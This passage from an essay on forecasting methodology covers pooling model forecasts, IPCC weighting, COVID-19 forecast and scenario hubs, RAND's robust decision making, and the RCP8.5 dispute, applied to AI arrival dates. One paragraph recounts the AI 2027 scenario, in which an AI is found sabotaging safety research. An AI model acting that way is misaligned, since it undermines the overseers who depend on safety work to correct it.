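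Averaging percentiles did badly in the example of the fast and slow models, but it has done well elsewhere. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proved that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities and a distribution that is never wider. In economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, the averaged percentiles were more accurate than the averaged probabilities.

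A linear pool can be too wide. If every forecaster's range is already about right, pooling adds the disagreement between forecasters to that width, so outcomes fall inside the pool's ranges more often than they should.

Howerton and colleagues (2023), writing about infectious disease forecasts, suggest choosing the method based on why the models disagree. If the models are noisy estimates of the same thing, their differences are like sampling error, and averaging percentiles removes some of it. If they represent different possibilities, only one of which can be right, the disagreement is real uncertainty, and a linear pool preserves it. An exponential and a superexponential curve for AI progress are different possibilities. Two analysts who fit the same curve and get slightly different slopes are closer to noise.

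Even if the fast and slow models were noisy estimates of one date, a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year would be too narrow, because two estimates with errors of one year should rarely differ by four. The Particle Data Group's formula gives a chi-squared of 8 for this pair, and therefore a scale factor of √8, or 2.8. Applying that factor increases the error on their average from 0.7 years to 2, which puts the 10th percentile at 2028.4. This is almost as early as the linear pool's 10th percentile, so the safer choice here doesn't depend much on why the models disagree.

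The largest test of combined forecasts came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups. Its ensemble combined the groups' figures at each percentile, using the median for most of the study period. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Only about two-thirds of the 27 individual models they evaluated beat a simple baseline, and their relative accuracy varied a lot over time and between places.

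This instability makes it hard to learn good weights. Researchers at the hub found that an equally weighted median was a good default, and that giving the best forecasters extra weight helped mainly where those forecasters kept performing well. People forecasting AI have far fewer outcomes to learn from, so roughly equal weights are also a sensible start for them, once they have merged near-duplicate models.

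The hub's record on cases was worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges while cases were growing in the winter wave of 2020 and the Delta and Omicron waves. Ensembles were still better than most individual models, but even the best forecasts were unreliable when the trend changed. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but it can't help much when nearly all of them fail to predict the same change in trend.

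### What the IPCC does with a range of models

Climate scientists have dozens of models, many of which share code and assumptions, so the spread between them doesn't measure everything that could be wrong. In its 2013 report, the IPCC took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its models' temperature projections for the end of the century. Read literally, that range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but the IPCC called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%.

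This adds a margin to a model average. If the errors follow a bell curve and the probability is exactly 66%, the margin makes the distribution about 1.7 times as wide. The IPCC did not move the centre because it had no general reason to think the models' projections were too hot or too cold.

By its 2021 report, the IPCC had a reason to weight climate models unequally. A standard way to compare the models is by how much warming they eventually project if carbon dioxide doubles. In the newest models this ranged from 1.8 °C to 5.6 °C, but other evidence, including past climates and observed warming, made anything above 5 °C very unlikely. A plain average would have given the hottest models the same weight as the rest. For its main temperature projections, the IPCC instead combined a simple model, tuned to its own assessment of the evidence, with methods that give less weight to models that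 don't match observed warming.

Across the two reports, the IPCC widened the range for errors that all the models might share, and reweighted the models when it had evidence against particular ones. An AI forecaster who has evidence against a model should likewise lower its weight, because moving the final date by a year or two would not reduce the faulty model's influence on the extreme percentiles.

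Some climate researchers also lower the weights of models that closely resemble each other. Otherwise, a research group could double its influence on the average by submitting a second version of its model. If an AI forecaster gives equal weight to five variants of the AI Futures Model and one model of a different kind, five-sixths of the total weight goes to a single view of how AI progresses.

### The model nobody wrote

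The main objection to model averaging is that the weights add up to 100% over the models someone has built. If the truth resembles none of them, no choice of weights will help. Before reasoning models appeared, a forecaster could have averaged every published trend and still missed the jump that reasoning models caused.

A forecaster can respond by reserving some weight for a model that nobody has written. Because that model has no equations, the forecaster has to give it a deliberately vague distribution. For example, the forecaster might spread 20% of the weight evenly over the 20 years from 2027 to 2047 and divide the other 80% equally between the fast and slow models.

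| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model plus a two-year margin | 2029.7 | 2031.0 | 2032.3 |
| Linear pool | 2028.2 | 2031.0 | 2033.8 |
| Linear pool with 20% reserved | 2028.2 | 2031.9 | 2037.0 |

The reserved weight leaves the security team's date unchanged and moves the 90th percentile more than three years later. This is partly because the example starts in 2027, which leaves far more room for a late surprise than an early one. The later shift would matter to a government that wants to avoid opening retraining centres too soon.

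The 20% and the even spread are both judgements, so this is still a margin. But a probability is easier to check than a number of added years, because the forecaster can count how often past outcomes fell outside the range of every model in use at the time. If four out of 20 did, 20% is a reasonable starting value.

Lifland combines both approaches by weighting the three methods and then moving the average later to allow for data shortages and unknown errors. This is defensible as long as the added margin covers only what the average leaves out. If one of the models already accounts for data shortages, or was included because progress might be slow, moving the average later for the same reason counts it twice.

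A forecaster also needs to justify the direction of a margin. Unknown errors in a single model might tend to make its dates too early, as Lifland believed in August. Once the forecaster has pooled fast and slow models, the direction of the remaining errors is less clear, and in November progress was faster than expected. Unless the forecaster can name a reason that applies to every model in the set, widening the range around the average is better than shifting the average.

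## Using scenarios instead of one adjusted forecast

A weighted average shows how likely the AI is to arrive by each date, but it can lead planners to prepare for a future that none of its models predicts. The weighted average (linear pool) of the fast and slow models had a median of 2031, but under each model the AI has only about a 6% chance of arriving within six months of that date. The average also leaves out what else will be happening when the AI arrives.

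A scenario describes a possible course of events, and planners can use it to test a plan without first agreeing how likely it is. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals the leading American company's AI model in early 2027. The company later finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. Because the theft has left China just a few months behind, the company could lose its lead during even a short pause. A company that planned to pause in this situation might overlook that risk if it looked only at forecast dates.

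Writing out the whole sequence can also show that a hoped-for outcome is hard to reach. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but struggled to find realistic international politics that would allow a longer slowdown.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, applies this kind of test systematically. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward, because it starts with a plan instead of a prediction:

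1. The people involved agree on their goals, list possible plans and list what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They compare the plans' failures and costs, improve the plans and repeat the process until they find one whose remaining failures they can tolerate.

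The third step produces the scenarios. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* explains that analysts can describe each cluster of troublesome futures as a story. This makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, since each one describes how a particular plan could fail.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California drew up a 25-year plan that didn't account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. It failed in about 120, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The failures had three conditions in common: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan performed reasonably well unless all three happened together, so a test that changed one assumption at a time would have missed the problem.

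RAND then tried a version in which the agency compared supply with demand every five years and acted if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle more water and store more in wet years, which brought them down to 25. Lempert and colleagues, who developed the method and so aren't neutral judges of it, report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the result. Nobody had estimated how likely each future was, so the 25 failures don't mean a 12.5% chance of failure.

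The method can also show when a conclusion depends on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies concluded that renewing it would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from zero to 100%, along with different values for 16 other uncertain quantities. At almost any level above zero, the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

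### Three plans and three arrival dates

The security team can do a small version of this by hand. As before, it loses nine units for each year its safeguards are late and one for each year they are early. It considers three plans:

- Build now and be ready in 18 months.
- Aim to be ready in five years.
- Do the groundwork now, keep it up to date for 0.3 units a year, and finish the last six months of work when a warning sign appears. The team assumes the sign will come three months before the AI, so the safeguards will be three months late.

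| Plan | Loss if AI arrives in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Ready in five years | 27 | 0 | 5 |
| Groundwork, then finish on warning | 2.85 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

If the team can tolerate a loss of up to six units, building now exceeds that limit if the AI arrives in ten years, and aiming for five years far exceeds it if the AI arrives in two. The groundwork plan stays within the limit for every date, although for each date some other plan does better.

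"Robust" has more than one definition, however. The groundwork plan has the smallest worst-case loss, at 5.25. Another common rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the date that occurs. The groundwork plan's largest regret is 3.75, in the five-year column, while building now never has a regret above 3.5, so a team using this rule would build now. Even without probabilities, the team still has to judge which rule to use.

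Based on the table, the groundwork plan has a lower expected loss than the five-year plan if the AI has more than about a 13% chance of arriving in two years, no matter how the remaining probability is split between the other two dates. So two people who put that chance at 20% and 60% can still agree to reject the five-year plan.

The groundwork plan depends on the warning sign. If the team misses it and resumes work only when the AI arrives, the safeguards are six months late and the losses rise to 5.1, 6 and 7.5. The plan then fails in the ten-year case too. The team should test the plan in a scenario without a warning before relying on a warning.

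### How people read *AI 2027*

When the project began, Kokotajlo's median for the scenario's central event, an explosion in AI capabilities, was 2027. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, says the median had moved to 2028 by publication. The authors kept 2027, partly because changing it would have been annoying, and it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely. The rest of the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. The post therefore suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving even faster.

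Even specialists seem to have taken 2027 for the median. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe Kokotajlo as moving his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. But his published median was already 2028 in April 2025, so this overstates the change by about a year.

Even a scenario this fast may not be a safe basis for planning. If *AI 2027* was right that its scenario was at the 80th percentile for speed, a security team that prepared only for the scenario's dates would have about a 20% chance of being late. The security team's potential losses justify accepting only a 10% chance, so it would need to prepare for an even faster scenario.

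A scenario's details also make it less likely to come true exactly as written. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in *AI 2027*. Any other specific set of goals would have been unlikely too. But choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story. Lifland's example was a drastic event with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but over the scenario's five years or so there is about an 84% chance of at least one such event. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more surprises.

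Planners shouldn't let a plan depend on the details of one scenario. If the company's safeguards work only against a theft by China in early 2027, planners need to retest them with a different thief and a different month.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate scientists have had a longer argument about a scenario that people mistook for a forecast. RCP8.5, published in 2011, describes a world in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that researchers chose it from near the 90th percentile of the available baselines, which are scenarios with no further effort to limit climate change. Most baselines had lower emissions, so RCP8.5 was pessimistic even for a world that made no further effort.

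Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that many studies of climate impacts nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued that falling clean-energy costs and a plateau in coal use were making the scenario less plausible every year, and that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* later compared SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, with a set of probabilistic projections. In those projections,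 the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those in SSP5-8.5 was well below 1%.

Other scientists thought the argument over the name mattered less. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to stop saying "business as usual" but called the change "just not very substantive". There is also a case for keeping a high-end scenario, because emissions are only one cause of uncertainty about warming. The climate may respond more strongly than expected, and natural processes may leave more carbon dioxide in the air.

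In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the next generation of climate scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and called the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible. The new high-emissions scenario has lower emissions, but WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* says warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. If emissions then stay roughly flat, warming by 2150 would be about the same as in RCP8.5, according to Hausfather and colleagues. They add that scientists now expect more harm from any given amount of warming than they used to.

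The critics are right about the label, but planners do need a severe case, as the defenders argue. An engineer can reasonably use a very high scenario to check whether a sea wall would hold. Using that scenario to estimate expected damage, however, adds a large unstated margin, which could divert money from more urgent needs.

The mislabelling can even make climate policy look too successful. A middle-of-the-road scenario based on current policies now gives about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues calculate that this is 1.7 °C below RCP8.5, but only about 0.7 °C below the average baseline. Anyone who treats RCP8.5 as the path the world used to be on therefore credits policy and technology with more than twice as much progress as they would if they used the average baseline.

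Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give the new scenarios probabilities, because the necessary judgements aren't widely shared. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so they still had to judge probability roughly when choosing which scenarios to include. They also assume that climate change does no harm to the economies producing the emissions, so that other researchers can calculate the harm separately. This assumption is hardest to believe in the high-emissions case, where the harm would be greatest.

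### Planning for COVID-19

The British government plans for emergencies with a "reasonable worst case", the worst outcome that officials consider plausible after discounting highly unlikely ones. Hospitals and ministries prepare for this single scenario, which serves as their margin. Officials build it from pessimistic assumptions instead of taking a stated percentile of a forecast.

The UK's reasonable worst case for the winter of 2020–21 was about 85,000 deaths from COVID-19. In that scenario, new infections in England stayed at 12,000 to 13,000 a day throughout October. A hospital that planned for this scenario and took "worst case" literally would have expected to have spare capacity. But in a paper dated October 14, the government's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, estimated that there were already 43,000 to 74,000 new infections a day. The UK eventually recorded roughly as many deaths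 as the worst case had allowed for, even though England went through two more national lockdowns.

In the United States, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020 as a longer-range counterpart to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Its teams used several scenarios at a time and projected what would happen if each scenario's assumptions held, usually three months to a year ahead. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* argues that health departments need to keep such projections separate from forecasts of what will happen.

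Most rounds combined two uncertainties with two levels each, such as high or low vaccination and fast or slow spread of a new variant, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine teams modelled all four, and the hub pooled their probabilities for each scenario.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared 14 published rounds of projections with what happened. They checked the assumptions separately from the projections, because a good model can produce inaccurate projections if the assumed vaccination rate is wrong.

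The assumptions did fairly well. For 14 of the 19 uncertainties that the researchers could check, the actual value fell between the high and low levels. But in half the rounds, an unanticipated variant took over and made the remaining projections obsolete. This happened after 22 weeks on average, and the hub needed about five of those weeks to produce and publish the results. Omicron emerged so quickly that the hub cancelled one round before publication.

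After Omicron, the hub began to include a hypothetical immune-evading variant in its scenarios, which then remained usable for the whole period that the researchers evaluated. Including this variant allowed for a surprise without identifying it, as a forecaster does by reserving some weight for a model that nobody has written.

To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues used only the weeks and scenarios in which the assumptions were close to reality:

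| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the pooled 95% ranges | 78–80% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single team's 95% ranges | 40–42% |
| Error score compared with assuming no change | 39–58% lower |
| Error score compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 41–104% higher |
| Weeks with the correct trend (rising, flat or falling) | 43%, against 33% by chance |
| Rising periods identified as rising | 24% |

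If errors follow a bell curve, the pooled ranges needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, and a typical team's about 3.6 times. So even when the scenario was right, the projections needed an extra margin for the models' errors. The comparison with four-week forecasts is harsh on the projections, since those forecasters had much more recent data for most of the period. But the projections also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the most realistic scenarios afterwards, which nobody using the projections at the time could have done.

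Good assumptions weren't enough to predict the Delta wave. Two rounds of the hub's projections had the variant's ability to spread about right, but missed the timing and size of the wave because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people's behaviour changed after a quiet early summer. The hub still warned officials that cases would probably rise again. It did much better during the first Omicron wave, helped by early data from South Africa.

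Officials often wanted to know how much a vaccination campaign would help, which required the difference between scenarios with and without it. Howerton and colleagues didn't test whether those differences were accurate, which would be difficult because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

### Planning when experts disagree about AI

RAND's 2026 review recommends using AI forecasts in much the same way, as material for scenarios rather than as dates to optimise around. It compares this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers then checked and revised it. The review isn't a systematic survey of the evidence, so it is mainly useful for organising decisions.

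The review gives arguments for and against assuming that AI will arrive soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe, while early spending on technical experts and testing would be useful in any case. But money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and badly designed rules could favour large companies or block useful research. The review warns that, taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early can justify almost any amount of precaution.

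Sarma and colleagues respond by dividing policies according to how much they depend on the date:

- Governments should build up their ability to test AI systems whatever date they expect.
- Security measures should assume the shorter plausible timelines and respond when AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, without waiting for companies to release it widely.
- Help for displaced workers can respond to measured changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to create the programmes beforehand.

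Like the cost-ratio rule, this puts the security team and the government's retraining centres on different schedules. But the review acknowledges that many of these preparations wouldn't be finished in time under the shortest timelines. A policy that takes five years to work isn't robust to AI arriving in two, even if it would be useful in every later scenario.

The review also recommends agreeing in advance on signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. The first sign may appear soon. If AI can already complete week-long tasks with a 50% success rate, and the length of task it can complete at that rate doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach three working weeks in about six months.

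Elsewhere, the review cautions against treating such signs as automatic tripwires. AI has already passed professional exams and surpassed difficult benchmarks without any major policy change. Planners have good reason to want flexibility, because nobody can specify the right response to every sign in advance. But if a sign only starts a discussion, the security team may act too late. Under its groundwork plan, the safeguards already arrive three months after the AI, and each further month of discussion adds another 0.75 units to the loss.

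### When a scenario needs a probability

Scenarios are most useful when people can agree on a plan but not on a forecast, or when the danger comes from several events happening together. They also suit plans that can change, because they show what to watch for. Lempert and colleagues accept that ordinary prediction works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. For example, a company deciding how many chips to order for next month probably doesn't need to compare 200 scenarios.

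Planners need probabilities when every affordable plan fails in at least one scenario. If the security team could choose only between building now and aiming for five years, it would have to weigh how likely each failure was. Calling a scenario "plausible" doesn't help much, because the word could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. A government that prepared equally for both would waste money on the first or do too little about the second.

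A forecaster can also use a scenario to avoid being wrong. A forecaster whose scenario has AI taking over coding in 2027 can claim to have seen it coming if it happens, and can say it was only a scenario if it doesn't. *AI 2027* made this excuse harder to use by including numerical forecasts, which its authors later graded. The Scenario Modeling Hub did the same by writing its assumptions as measurable quantities, such as vaccination rates.

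AI scenario writers can do the same without giving every detail a probability. They can say how likely they think the main event is by the scenario's date, and which early measurements would rule the scenario out. For example, a writer might put the Automated Coder in December 2027, give a 25% chance of it arriving by then, and promise to withdraw the scenario if coding uplift is still below 3x in June. A security team could then decide whether a one-in-four chance is worth preparing for, and everyone could check in June whether to keep using the scenario.
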